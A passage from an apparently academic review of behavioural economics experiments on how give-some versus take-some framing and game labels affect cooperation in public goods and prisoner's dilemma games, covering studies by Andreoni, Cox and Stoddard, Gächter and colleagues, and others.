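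Two experimenters could run take-some games with identical payoffs and get different levels of cooperation if one presents the pool as common property and the other presents each player's maximum as a personal allowance. The give-take gap could then differ between the two experiments in size, or even in sign, although people behave the same way when they give.

In a 2000 experiment, Van Dijk and Wilke studied which rule people follow when they divide the burden. Suppose one player has 30 tokens, another has 10, and together they must put 20 into a pool. If each contributes the same proportion, they give 15 and 5. If they aim to finish with equal amounts, the richer player gives all 20 and both keep 10. People deciding how much to give or leave tended toward equal proportions, while those deciding how much to take or keep tended toward equal final amounts. According to Kopelman and colleagues,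 this shift of attention accounted for much of the difference between the two kinds of game. However, when everyone starts with the same number of tokens, both rules lead to the same contributions for a given total, so the shift cannot by itself explain a gap in the level of cooperation.

### Andreoni's experiment

In public goods experiments, people typically contributed about half their tokens in the first round and were still contributing 20 to 40% in the tenth. In experiments where players harm one another, for instance by depleting a common resource, behaviour usually settled near the prediction for selfish players, and sometimes people depleted the resource even faster than predicted. Andreoni wanted to know whether the difference between helping and harming could explain part of this contrast when the payoffs stayed the same.

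He recruited 80 economics students in two sessions of 40, and in each session divided them at random between two rooms, one for each set of instructions. They played in groups of five for ten rounds, and the computer formed new groups after every round. Each player had 60 tokens per round. A token in the private account, the "Individual Exchange", paid its owner 1 cent. A token in the "Group Exchange" paid half a cent to each of the five players. Each player earned 60 cents in a round if everyone free rode and $1.50 if everyone cooperated. After each round, players learned the group's total contribution and their own earnings, but not what any other player had contributed. They earned an average of $8.24 for about 50 minutes.

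The positive instructions explained that every token in the Group Exchange benefits all five members. A player who keeps *x* tokens and contributes *g*, while the other four contribute *G* in total, earns

*x* + *g*/2 + *G*/2.

The negative instructions described the same payoffs through the private account. The other four players have 240 tokens between them, so if they keep *X*, they contribute *G* = 240 − *X*. Substituting this into the formula gives

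*x* + *g*/2 + 120 − *X*/2.

Players in this condition therefore read that they would receive 120 cents automatically each round and that each token anyone put into the Individual Exchange would cost every other player half a cent.

| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed, benefits described | 47.5% | 36.5% | 20.9% | 33.6% |
| Tokens contributed, harms described | 27.8% | 16.1% | 1.0% | 16.2% |
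| Players contributing nothing, benefits described | 30.0% | 32.5% | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| Players contributing nothing, harms described | 47.5% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 63.5% |

The difference over all ten rounds was 17 percentage points. Confusion about the payoffs is unlikely to explain it, because only one of the 80 students failed a test of the incentives after the last round. Andreoni remarked that if economists had seen only the negative version, cooperation in these games might not have puzzled them much, since almost everyone in that version was free riding by the end.

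His statistical test for the full ten rounds compares individual players' average contributions as if they were independent, although the players had been meeting in changing groups and reacting to what they saw. The first round is free of this problem, and the difference was significant there too, but it came almost entirely from one of the two sessions. In that session, players contributed 58.3% under the positive instructions and 22.9% under the negative ones. In the other, the figures were 36.7% and 32.7%, and the gap widened only in later rounds. Both sessions ended with clearly more cooperation under the positive instructions, but the evidence that the difference starts with the first decision is weak.

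The experiment changed only the description, so the 17 points measure a difference between describing benefits and describing harms. But later authors usually group it with experiments in which people actually take.

### What economists found afterwards

Two later studies replicated Andreoni's result with much the same design. Park (2000) put players into new groups every round, told them the group's total, and found more cooperation under the positive wording. Isaksen and colleagues later found the same in their linear game.

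*Frames and Games*, a preliminary paper by Brandts and Schwieren (2004), found no significant difference in average contributions between three descriptions of the same decisions. In the experiment, 144 students in Barcelona each made ten decisions with different payoffs, in groups of two or four, with 25 tokens per decision. Each student saw one description. In the first, players invested tokens in a public account or kept them in a private one. The second swapped the verbs, so that players kept tokens in the public account or invested them in the private one. The third followed Andreoni's negative instructions. Students who read the third description were more likely to contribute nothing and also more likely to contribute everything, and these tendencies cancelled out in the average over the ten decisions.

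The direction of the difference also changed with the payoffs. In a two-player decision where a contribution brought little to the other player, students contributed about 4 tokens more under Andreoni's negative wording than under the ordinary one. In another two-player decision, where a contribution brought the other player six times as much, they contributed about 4 tokens fewer under the negative wording. One or two differences of this size could arise by chance among ten comparisons, but the result is a reason not to draw conclusions about the gap from a single set of payoffs.

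Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman (1998), in *Public good provision and public bad prevention*, studied a threshold game in which each player either contributed or did not. They presented it as either providing something good or preventing something bad, and the two versions were strategically equivalent. People behaved alike in both for about the first five of twenty rounds. After that, they cooperated more in the version about providing something good, and the difference grew. Sonnemans and colleagues explained the divergence with a simple model of learning and, according to Kopelman and colleagues, argued that a theory of framing has to cover what players learn from the consequences of their choices.

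The results of experiments with real withdrawals from a shared account are less uniform. In 2015, Khadjavi and Lange found more cooperation when people gave than when they withdrew, in groups that stayed together and learned their total. Cox, Ostrom, Sadiraj and Walker found no framing effect in 2013 when people played once and received no feedback. A follow-up by Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, with fixed groups whose members saw one another's individual decisions, also found none. Some reviewers list a one-shot experiment published by Cubitt, Drouvelis and Gächter in 2011 among the null results, while others list it among those that favour giving.

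Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, compared giving and taking in a dictator game and in a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of a social dilemma. The frame affected both behaviour and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma but had no effect in the dictator game. In Deutchman and Sullivan (2018), *The Dark Triad and framing effects predict selfish behavior*, players chose how much to cooperate on a continuous scale and cooperated more in the give frame.

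| Experiment | Groups and repetition | What players learned about others | Sign of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewer and Kramer | small or large groups, shrinking pool | state of the pool | negative |
| Rutte, Wilke and Messick | one decision | | none |
| Fleishman | same group, repeated | group total | none |
| Andreoni | five players, new groups for ten rounds | group total | positive, 17 points |
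| Sonnemans and colleagues | threshold game, twenty rounds | | none at first, then positive |
| Park | new groups, repeated | group total | positive |
| Cubitt, Drouvelis and Gächter | one decision | individual decisions | none, or positive in some reviews |
| Cox, Ostrom, Sadiraj and Walker | one decision | nothing | none |
| Khadjavi and Lange | same group, repeated | group total | positive |
| Goerg and colleagues | two players | | positive |

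### What players learn about one another

In 2015, the economists Caleb Cox and Brock Stoddard tested whether feedback and matching could explain the mixed results. (The Cox who ran the experiment with Ostrom is James Cox.) They recruited 252 students at the University of South Dakota, who played in groups of three for fifteen rounds and earned $18.74 on average.

In the give-some frame, each of the three players had 80 tokens, and each token put in the group account paid 0.75 to every member. In the take-some frame, the group account started with 540 tokens and each player could withdraw up to 80. Each token withdrawn was worth 1 to the player who took it and removed 2.25 from the account, which was split equally at the end, so every member's share fell by 0.75. In both frames, each player earned 80 if everyone free rode and 180 if everyone cooperated. The instructions did not use the words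 "give" and "take".

Cox and Stoddard also varied group membership and feedback. Half of the conditions kept the same three people together for all fifteen rounds, and half reshuffled the groups after every round. Under each arrangement, some players learned only the group's total, while others also learned what each of the other two members had done.

In the first round, people cooperated more in the take-some frame in all four pairs of conditions. Three of these differences were significant at the 5% level, and the fourth just missed it. Nobody had received any feedback yet, so the initial gap could not have been a response to what others had done. Over all fifteen rounds, most of the difference in average cooperation disappeared. In reshuffled groups, the frame had no significant effect. In fixed groups, average cooperation was highest when players in the take-some frame saw individual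 decisions, but it was not significantly higher than in the give-some frame with the same feedback.

The frame had a clearer effect on the spread of choices. In fixed groups that learned only the total, the odds of complete free riding were more than nine times as high in the take-some frame. When fixed groups took tokens and also saw individual decisions, both free riding and full cooperation became more common, and more than half of all decisions were at one extreme or the other. Brandts and Schwieren had seen a similar pattern with Andreoni's wording. Cox and Stoddard conjectured that taking brings out a norm of leaving everything. Someone who breaks that norm by taking a little may feel he might as well take the maximum.

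Cox and Stoddard explain the mixed results mainly by extreme choices, which make averages unreliable. Suppose that half of the players free ride and half cooperate fully in both frames, so that the true gap is zero. With 30 independent players in each frame, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for each average and about 13 for the gap between them. More than four in ten such experiments would show a gap of over 10 points in either direction by chance. Players in fixed groups also influence one another, so 30 of them provide less information than 30 independent people. In Cox and Stoddard's estimates, when the others' average contribution was one token higher in one round, a player contributed about 0.8 tokens more in the next if the group stayed together, and about 0.3 more if it did not. Fixed groups can therefore magnify a chance difference in the first round as easily as one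 that the frame caused.

The experiment also has weaknesses. After noticing extreme choices in the fixed groups that took tokens and saw individual decisions, Cox and Stoddard ran a third session of that condition alone. The extremes appeared again, but that condition's sample was larger than the others and had 32 men and 13 women. The reshuffled conditions had only two sessions each, so they contained few independent observations.

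The participants' sex may affect the gap between giving and leaving. Cox and Stoddard found that taking changed cooperation differently for men and women. Cooperation fell slightly among men and rose slightly among women, though neither change was clear on its own. Caleb Cox's earlier experiment and one by Fujimoto and Park also found that men responded more strongly to the frame. A positive gap could therefore appear in an experiment with mostly men but not in one with mostly women.

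### Whether the two traditions disagree

Brewer and Kramer's result differs from Andreoni's, but psychologists' and economists' results do not split neatly along these lines. The psychologists' experiments on De Dreu and McCusker's list show no overall tendency in either direction. In his survey of the psychological work, Andreoni found that the experiment closest to his own, an unpublished one by Schwartz-Shea, matched his result, with 85% cooperation in the public goods version and 65% in the public "bads" version. Of the six less comparable studies, he counted one that supported his result, four with no significant effect, and one with slightly more cooperation by taking.

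Cox and Stoddard listed 17 earlier papers on linear games like the one with 80 tokens. Eight found more cooperation in the giving version, seven found no difference, and two found more in the taking version. If the frame never mattered, 17 tests at the 5% level should produce about one significant result, so chance probably doesn't explain the eight results with more cooperation in the giving version, unless many null results went unpublished.

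The counts below are for the same 17 papers, sorted by design. One paper tested games with the group total and games without feedback, and it is counted under the group total.

| Design | More cooperation by giving | No difference | More cooperation by taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partners every round | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| New partners every round | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| One decision | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Players learn the group total | 6 | 3 | 1 |
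| Players learn individual decisions | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Players learn nothing | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Positive gaps appear mostly in experiments that reshuffle the groups, and no experiment that revealed individual decisions found one. But these papers also differ in payoffs, wording and country, so matching and feedback may not determine the sign of the gap. Cox and Stoddard varied matching and feedback within one experiment and did not find this pattern. Their reshuffled groups that learned only the total had the same matching and feedback as Andreoni's but showed no positive gap.

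Two other differences between those experiments may matter more. In his negative instructions, Andreoni repeatedly told players how much their private tokens would cost the others, whereas Cox and Stoddard changed where the tokens started. Players also gave up half a cent for each token they contributed in Andreoni's game, but only a quarter of a token's value in Cox and Stoddard's. Brandts and Schwieren's result suggests that payoffs can change how people respond to the wording.

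De Dreu and McCusker proposed that a loss frame strengthens whichever inclination a person already has, so it raises cooperation among people who care about the joint payoff and lowers it among people who care only about their own. They used a two-player game in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other player gets nothing. In the loss version, they subtracted 4 from every payoff. If losses count double and the other player cooperates, someone who cares about the sum of the two payoffs compares 6 for cooperating with 4 for defecting in the gain version, and −4 with −8 in the loss version, so the advantage of cooperating doubles from 2 to 4. Someone who cares only about his own payoff compares 3 with 4 in the gain version and −2 with 0 in the loss version, so the advantage of defecting doubles from 1 to 2.

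Their three experiments largely supported this. In the loss frame, cooperatively minded people cooperated more and individualists cooperated less. A third group, who wanted to earn more than the other player, cooperated very little in either frame. If giving tokens away feels like a loss, the give-take gap should be positive for cooperative people and negative for individualists, and the average gap would depend on how many of each are in the sample. De Dreu and McCusker also argued, from a review of more than a dozen earlier studies, that instructions stressing personal gain should favour cooperation by taking, while instructions stressing the benefit to the group should favour cooperation by giving.

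This would explain why experiments with identical payoffs find opposite framing effects, but the support is indirect. De Dreu and McCusker changed the sign of the payoffs rather than having players give to or take from a pool. The individualists may also outweigh the others in many samples. Deutchman and Sullivan gave 1,400 people online a hypothetical prisoner's dilemma and found more betrayal overall when they described the outcomes as losses.

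Ownership is another possible explanation, and the most striking evidence for it comes from experiments on donations. In *Charitable giving*, Keser, Kliemt and Späth (2023) put ten euros in coins in front of each of 239 participants in Göttingen. Half read that the money was for them unless they decided otherwise (the giving version), and half read that it was for a Red Cross organisation unless they decided otherwise (the taking version). Without further information about the charity, people donated 11.6% of the money in the giving version and 52.9% in the taking version. When they heard more about the charity and watched a video about it, the figures were 24.6% and 46.9%.

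These gaps are negative and much larger than those in the games with shared pools. Part of the difference may come from the response format, because typing zero meant donating nothing in one version and everything in the other. Other donation experiments and dictator games have had mixed results, but Keser and colleagues cite none in their review that found more generosity in the giving version.

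The results therefore tend to differ between dictator games and social dilemmas. The gap is zero or negative when one person decides alone, and more often positive when the outcome also depends on what others do, although Cox and Stoddard's first round is a clear exception. One possible reason is that people hesitate to take what belongs to someone else, but also expect others to cooperate less when the available action is taking. Only the hesitation can affect a dictator game, because nobody else's choice matters. In a social dilemma, the lower expectation can outweigh the hesitation, at least among conditional cooperators. The change in beliefs that Goerg and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma fits this account, but average levels of cooperation cannot separate the frame's effect on what people expect from its effect on what they would do with the same expectations.

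## Whether the frame changes preferences, beliefs or understanding

A player may cooperate less in the take-some frame because he is less willing to match what others do, because he expects them to cooperate less, or because he misreads the payoffs. As Gächter and colleagues point out, a free rider and a conditional cooperator who expects nothing from the others both contribute zero. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to find out what each would do if the others contributed more.

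### The strategy method

In the strategy method, players state in advance what they would do in every situation they might face. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr adapted it to public goods games in 2001, and Gächter and colleagues used that version for the 80-token game.

Each player first makes an ordinary decision about how many tokens to give or take. Each then fills in a 21-row table with the number they would give or take for each possible average of the other three players' decisions, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 20. A random draw then picks one player in each group. The other three players' ordinary decisions count, and the chosen player's decision is the table entry for their average. Because any player might be picked and any row might count, an insincere entry can lose the player money.

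Suppose the other three players give 0, 2 and 4 tokens, an average of 2. If the chosen player wrote 1 in the row for 2, the pool holds 7 tokens and each member receives 2.8 units. If she wrote 19, the pool holds 25 tokens and each member receives 10 units. In the take-some frame, the others would have withdrawn 20, 18 and 16 tokens, an average of 18, and writing 19 in the row for 18 would be equivalent to giving 1.

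Each row fixes what the others do, so a player's entry doesn't depend on what they expect the others to do. Gächter and colleagues call a player a conditional cooperator if their entries, converted into tokens given to or left in the pool, never fall as the others' average contribution rises, or if the entries and that average have a strong positive correlation. A free rider contributes nothing in every row. Everyone else falls into a third category, including people who contribute the same positive amount whatever the others do and people who contribute less as the others contribute more.

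The experimenters measure beliefs separately by having players guess the others' average contribution and paying them for accuracy. If a player expects an average of 12 and entered 10 in the table's row for 12, the predicted contribution is 10. In a later one-shot game, these predictions came within two tokens of the actual decision for 62% of players in the give-some frame and 63% in the take-some frame, so the method works about equally well in both. But it can't show why someone matches the others, because a selfish player who wrongly thinks that matching pays would fill in the table the same way.

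### Both willingness and expectations fall

Gächter and colleagues had 704 students in Nottingham fill in the table for one of the two frames. Afterwards, 288 made a single decision in a new group, 256 played 27 rounds in groups that changed every round, and the remaining 160 played 27 rounds with the same partners. Players in the repeated games did not know how many rounds there would be and learned only aggregate results after each round.

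| | Give-some | Take-some |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 64% | 42% |
| Free riders | 17% | 28% |
| Neither | 19% | 30% |
| Cooperation, single decision | 41% | 30% |
| Cooperation expected of others, single decision | 48% | 39% |
| Cooperation, changing groups, first round | 37% | 28% |
| Cooperation, changing groups, all rounds | 10% | 9% |
| Cooperation, fixed groups, first round | 52% | 35% |
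| Cooperation, fixed groups, all rounds | 21% | 13% |

The gap was 11 percentage points in the single decision and 17 in the first round with fixed partners. In changing groups, the first-round difference just missed significance at the 5% level, and cooperation then collapsed in both frames. In fixed groups, the difference over all 27 rounds was significant and was clearest in the first nine. The later rounds showed no significant difference when tested separately, although average cooperation was still higher in the giving frame. With only 20 fixed groups in each frame, the experiment had little power to detect a difference late in the game.

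The frame changes more than what people expect of others, since people's answers in the tables differed between frames even for the same hypothetical behaviour. It also changes expectations. Players who made a single decision expected the others to contribute 9.6 tokens in the give-some frame and leave 7.8 in the take-some frame. Both expectations were too optimistic, as the actual averages were 8.2 and 6.0. A conditional cooperator may therefore cooperate less in the take-some frame both because they expect less cooperation from others and because they respond less cooperatively to the same behaviour.

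Gächter and colleagues also sorted the tables with a statistical procedure that groups similar ones without defining the types beforehand. This produced two groups of conditional cooperators: strong ones, who nearly match the others' contributions, and weak ones, who contribute about 13 tokens when the others contribute 20. The strong type made up 39% of players in the give-some frame and 32% in the take-some frame, while the weak type fell from 20% to 7%. The weak type therefore accounted for most of the drop in conditional cooperation, as one would expect if the frame sways people who are already close to indifferent.

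*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* found that label frames had mixed effects on contributions, but there too the frame changed how strongly preferences and beliefs influenced cooperation.

### How a weaker response unravels cooperation

Small differences in conditional cooperation can lead to large differences in contributions when a group plays repeatedly. Suppose four players each contribute 10 tokens in the first round, and in each later round contribute a fixed fraction of what the other three averaged in the round before. The fraction is 0.95 in one group and 0.85 in another.

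| Round | Tokens each player contributes, response of 0.95 | Tokens each player contributes, response of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 2.3 |

The groups' contributions differ by one token in the second round and by four in the tenth, when the first group has kept 63% of its initial cooperation and the second 23%. Nobody in either group free rides or changes how they respond to others. Each player contributes slightly less than the others did, and everyone then responds to the lower average.

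A single free rider does more damage. If three players match the others' average exactly and the fourth never contributes, each of the three sees two people contributing and one contributing nothing. They therefore cut their contributions by a third every round, and a contribution of 10 tokens in round one falls to about 0.3 by round ten. In the give-some frame, where 17% of people are free riders, 47% of random groups of four would contain none. In the take-some frame, where 28% are, 27% of groups would contain none.

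In the actual repeated games, Gächter and colleagues estimated how much more a player contributed when the others' average had been one token higher in the previous round. In fixed groups, the increase was 0.64 tokens in the give-some frame and 0.42 in the take-some frame, compared with 0.43 and 0.17 in changing groups. These responses are much weaker than those in the example, but players also contributed a token or two regardless of what the others had done, which kept cooperation from disappearing entirely.

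The estimates are correlational, and the result depends partly on the method. When Gächter and colleagues related contributions to what players currently expected instead of what they had just seen, the difference between the frames remained significant in changing groups but not in fixed ones. They preferred to use what players had just seen because players may adjust their stated expectations to justify what they already plan to do.

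The tables and beliefs also help explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Gächter and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments. For each frame, they randomly drew 60 tables and 60 beliefs, matching the median sample size in comparable studies, and paired them to calculate contributions. Cooperation was lower in the take-some frame in 70% of the simulated experiments and higher in about 30%, although all the experiments drew from the same pool of people.

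Simulated cooperation in the take-some frame averaged 91% of its level in the give-some frame, compared with 73% in the real single decision. By the simulation's standard, then, the real experiment happened to produce a rather large gap. But the simulation pairs one person's table with another person's belief, so it removes any tendency for willing cooperators to expect more of others. It also draws only from the Nottingham participants, so it can't show how often the gap would be negative in a different population.

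### Kindness, guilt and punishment

Gächter and colleagues ran new experiments in 2022, first repeating the comparison with 703 Americans recruited online. Cooperation in a single decision was 52% in the give-some frame and 39% in the take-some frame. In the give-some frame, 80% of players were conditional cooperators and 8% were free riders, compared with 67% and 17% in the take-some frame.

They also invited some of the original students back after four months. Of the 119 who came, 66% in the give-some frame and 59% in the take-some frame fell into the same category as before, compared with 46% and 35% expected by chance. The categories therefore reflect lasting differences between people, though more than a third of the participants changed category.

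If people reciprocate kindness, the frame might affect cooperation by changing how kind the same contribution looks. Gächter and colleagues described one version of the game to each of 185 students and 401 people online who had not played it. They asked them to rate, from −100 to +100, how kind it would be for the other three players to contribute an average of 0, 10 or 20 tokens. Contributing 10 or 20 tokens seemed kinder in the give-some frame than leaving the same number in the take-some frame, although one of the four comparisons narrowly missed the 5% significance level. Contributing nothing seemed less kind than withdrawing everything. Kindness ratings therefore rose more steeply with cooperation in the give-some frame, which would give players a stronger reason to match one another.

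Revealed altruism fits part of this evidence, since it predicts stronger conditional cooperation in the give-some frame. The theory's axioms do not cover judgments of kindness. If one extends them in the natural way, every level of cooperation, including zero, should seem kinder in the give-some frame, but people judged zero cooperation less kind in that frame. The prediction of stronger conditional cooperation also assumes that players treat the initial position of the tokens as the status quo. If their status quo is instead the money they had before entering the laboratory, the theory predicts no difference between the frames.

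Guilt aversion is no better an explanation. In two online surveys, people did not report that they would feel guiltier about free riding in the give-some frame, though they may still think others expect more of them in that frame.

The results of the 2017 punishment experiments do not fit the kindness ratings well. Gächter and colleagues had another 172 students play in fixed groups and let them punish one another after each round. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 unit and the recipient 3. Players in the take-some frame punished group members who cooperated less than themselves more heavily than players in the give-some frame did, although the later surveys found that people consider taking everything less unkind than giving nothing. Punishment raised cooperation to 55% in the give-some frame and 54% in the take-some frame, which almost eliminated the gap.

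Gächter and colleagues suggest that people punish more in the take-some frame to make up for weaker voluntary cooperation. They also checked whether players who could not punish retaliated by cooperating less. These players did cooperate less after others fell short, but this response was stronger in the give-some frame, so retaliation does not explain why cooperation was lower in the take-some frame.

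### Fast and slow decisions

The frame may also affect people before they have decided what they want to do. The social heuristics hypothesis holds that people learn to cooperate in everyday dealings, where it usually benefits them, and carry the habit into one-off games. If so, time to think should reduce cooperation. The self-control account predicts the opposite, because it holds that people's first impulse is selfish and that reflection restrains it.

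Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, tested both ideas with 3,653 people in the United Kingdom. Participants played once in groups of four, with 10 tokens each. In the first study, some had to decide within ten seconds, some had to wait at least ten seconds, and others had no time limit. Cooperation was about 5 points higher in the give-some frame without a time limit and 7 points higher with one, but the time limits made no difference.

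Participants' survey answers suggested that ten seconds had left them enough time to deliberate, so the second study cut the deadline to five. The gap between the frames was 7.2 points under this time pressure and 1.3 points among people who had to wait. Time pressure lowered cooperation in the take-some frame but left the average in the give-some frame unchanged, which supports the self-control account for taking. In the give-some frame, an exploratory analysis found that complete free riding rose from 0.8% under pressure to 4.8% after a delay, which gives some support to the other hypothesis.

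The evidence that the gap depends on time is weak. The interaction was barely significant, and the first study showed no sign of it. The average response under the five-second deadline took 5.2 seconds, so some participants must have missed it. Differences between the frames also persisted when people had time to reflect. Over both studies, 63% of people were conditional cooperators in the give-some frame and 52% in the take-some frame. People expected others to cooperate at rates of 60% and 51%, respectively, and the time limits did not affect these expectations.

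Isler and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation and beliefs explain why people cooperate in one-shot games. Their data support this explanation for the level of cooperation, but less well for the difference between frames. Combining each person's conditional cooperation table with that person's beliefs predicts cooperation of 57.6% in the give-some frame and 55.6% in the take-some frame, a difference of 2 points. Actual cooperation was 66.3% and 60.9%, a difference of 5.4 points. Something the tables did not capture must account for the rest of the difference.

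Social norms are one possible explanation for the framing effect. In the first study, participants estimated how appropriate others would find different decisions, and were paid when their estimates matched other people's. They rated giving nothing as less appropriate than taking everything, and giving everything as more appropriate than leaving everything. The difference in appropriateness between full cooperation and free riding was therefore larger in the give-some frame, and the Krupka–Weber model predicts more cooperation when that difference is larger.

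### How much of the gap is confusion

The strongest evidence that framing works through confusion comes from a Danish experiment. Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, in *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments*, found that the frame significantly changed people's conditional cooperation in the full sample. Once they removed everyone who misperceived the incentives, the effect was no longer significant.

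*Cooperation, Framing and Political Attitudes (Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, 2017)* describes the experiment, which used a random sample of Danish adults, a more varied group than the usual students. Each member of a four-person group decided how much of 50 kroner to give to a pool or take from it, and the experimenters doubled the money in the pool before dividing it equally. Participants made a single decision and then filled in a strategy table. Afterwards they answered six paid questions about how much an imaginary person would contribute when the other players contributed nothing, half or everything. In three of the questions this person cared only about his own payoff, and in the other three he cared only about the payoffs of others.

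According to Gächter and colleagues, 51% of the Danish participants in the give-some frame and 41% in the take-some frame showed some misperception. Many failed to see that free riding always earns a player the most, particularly in the give-some frame. A selfish player who wrongly thinks he should contribute more when others do will look like a conditional cooperator. If more people make this mistake in the give-some frame, the frame will appear to have made them more willing to cooperate. Burton-Chellew and co-authors argued more broadly in 2016 that much conditional cooperation is mistaken.

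Gächter and colleagues responded with an experiment on 696 new students. The students had to answer ten standard questions about payoffs correctly before continuing. They then answered eight more for a small payment before filling in their strategy tables. Four of the eight were about what players would earn in particular cases. The other four were about how much someone should contribute to maximize their own earnings, or the group's, when the others contributed nothing or everything.

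The students answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but those in the give-some frame did slightly worse. In that frame, 22% of answer sets had at least one mistake about earnings, compared with 13% in the take-some frame. For the questions about goals, the figures were 37% and 29%. The mistaken belief that a selfish player should contribute more when the others do was less common, at 13% and 5%.

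| Students kept in the analysis | Conditional cooperators, give-some / take-some | Free riders, give-some / take-some |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 51% / 34% | 27% / 39% |
| No mistake about earnings | 49% / 34% | 29% / 41% |
| No mistake about goals | 45% / 35% | 32% / 43% |
| No mistaken belief that matching pays | 46% / 34% | 31% / 41% |

Removing students who made mistakes reduced the difference in conditional cooperation from 17 points to between 10 and 15, but the difference remained significant each time. The difference in free riding hardly changed. In a subsample of 200 students who also rated kindness, the frames still produced different ratings after the same exclusions, so misreading the payoffs does not seem to cause the difference in perceived kindness.

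Excluding students who made mistakes is an imperfect correction because the frame affects who makes them, so the students who remain in the two frames are no longer randomly assigned groups. A harsher calculation keeps everyone in the sample but assumes that no student who wrongly thought matching pays would have been a conditional cooperator with a correct understanding. A fifth of the conditional cooperators in the give-some frame held this belief, compared with fewer than 3% in the take-some frame. If they are no longer counted as conditional cooperators, the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 41% in the give-some frame and 33% in the take-some frame. The difference between the frames shrinks from 17 points to 8, so on this assumption the mistake accounts for about half of it.

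Treating every mistake about goals the same way leaves only about 3 points, but that goes too far. The question students most often got wrong was how to maximise the group's earnings when the others contribute nothing, and that mistake would not make a selfish player match anyone's contribution.

Gächter and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from the Danish one. Their students misunderstood the game less often than the general population did, and they answered the questions before filling in the tables rather than afterwards. Conditional cooperation was 9 to 12 points lower than among the earlier Nottingham students in both frames, perhaps because answering the questions first corrected mistakes or drew attention to money. The decline was similar in the two frames, so it probably does not explain the remaining difference.

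The Danish data do not suggest that confusion is the main influence on behaviour either. In *Understanding the nature of cooperation variability*, Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström found that the frame had little effect on average cooperation but a substantial effect on how much it varied between people. Differences in beliefs about others explained almost all of that effect. Fosgaard and colleagues also report that left-wing participants cooperated more when taking than when giving, while the frame made no difference among right-wing participants. Whether people cooperate more when giving or when taking may therefore depend on who takes part.

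Among British participants, the take-some frame made a player's own interest easier to see, while the give-some frame made the group's interest easier to see. Isler and colleagues asked them which decision would earn a player the most and which would earn the group the most. In the take-some frame, 62% answered the question about the player correctly, compared with 44% in the give-some frame. For the question about the group, 60% answered correctly in the take-some frame and 75% in the give-some frame.

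In their second study, Isler and colleagues found no significant effect of the frame on cooperation when they controlled separately for people's answers to the two comprehension questions. They did find one when they controlled instead for whether someone answered both correctly. The first result is compatible with the frame working largely by directing attention to one interest or the other. It does not show that the frame has no effect, because the frame itself changed which questions people answered correctly.

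## What names and stories do, and what pooled human data show

A label frame changes only the name or story of a game. In experiments with people, some labels have doubled cooperation and many have had no clear effect. In a few experiments, people cooperated less under the friendlier name.

### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) reports the best-known label experiment. Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots played a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. Half of each group played under a name that suggested a community, and the other half under one that suggested Wall Street or a stock market. In both groups, first-round cooperation was roughly 30 to 40 percentage points higher under the community name. Cooperation fell in later rounds as players answered defection with defection, but stayed higher under the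 community name.

Gerlach and Jaeger (2016), in *Another frame, another game?*, say the effect doubled the cooperation rate. Bernold and colleagues, in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, put the difference at 34.6 percentage points. Together these figures imply that about 35% cooperated under one name and 70% under the other.

Liberman and colleagues also asked people who knew the players (residential assistants at Stanford and instructors in the air force) to predict who would cooperate in the first round. The players' reputations did not predict their choices. The raters also underestimated the effect of the game's name, changing their predictions by only about 15 to 20 points when they considered how a player would act under the other name.

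The sample is too small to show that character has no effect. If half of 48 players had a cooperative reputation and half did not, the difference between the two halves would have a standard error of about 14 points, so a real difference of 20 points could easily go unnoticed.

Bernold and colleagues measured people's dispositions more directly. Their 188 participants in Zurich first made 15 choices about dividing money with a stranger, which gave each a score for concern for others. They then played a public goods game with the same payoffs as the 80-token game, under one of four names. The score's correlation with contributions was 0.64 in the "Community Game" and 0.51 when the name was simply "Game". In the "Wall Street Game" the correlation was 0.21, not significantly different from zero. How well a person's concern for others predicts cooperation may therefore depend on the game's name.

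### Whether names work through expectations

In 2012, Tore Ellingsen and co-authors tested whether a game's name affects cooperation by changing what players expect of each other. When both players of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma chose at the same time, the cooperation rate was 18.5 percentage points higher in the "Community Game" than in the "Stock Market Game". In a sequential version, the second player already knew the first player's choice, so the name could still have changed how much he wanted to cooperate but not what he expected the other player to do. The effect of the name disappeared in this version, and also when only one of the two players controlled his own action.

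For example, suppose that each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and his partner earns nothing. A player who dislikes exploiting a cooperator as much as losing 2 units values lone defection at only 2. He therefore prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. If he thinks his partner will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* to him and defecting is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so he cooperates if *q* is above one half.

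A name that raises *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 changes his decision without changing his preferences. When he moves second, he already knows whether his partner has cooperated, so the name can no longer affect his decision through *q*. The name's effect on a first player is less clear, because he still has to predict whether the second will return his cooperation, and a name could affect that prediction.

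Bernold and colleagues also used the strategy method, and found that the mix of conditional cooperators, free riders and other types did not differ significantly between the four names. Stated contributions were somewhat higher under the Wall Street name than under the community name, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This was the only significant difference among six pairs of names, so it may be due to chance. Names seem to differ in this respect from the give-some and take-some frames, which changed people's stated responses in the experiments by Gächter and colleagues.

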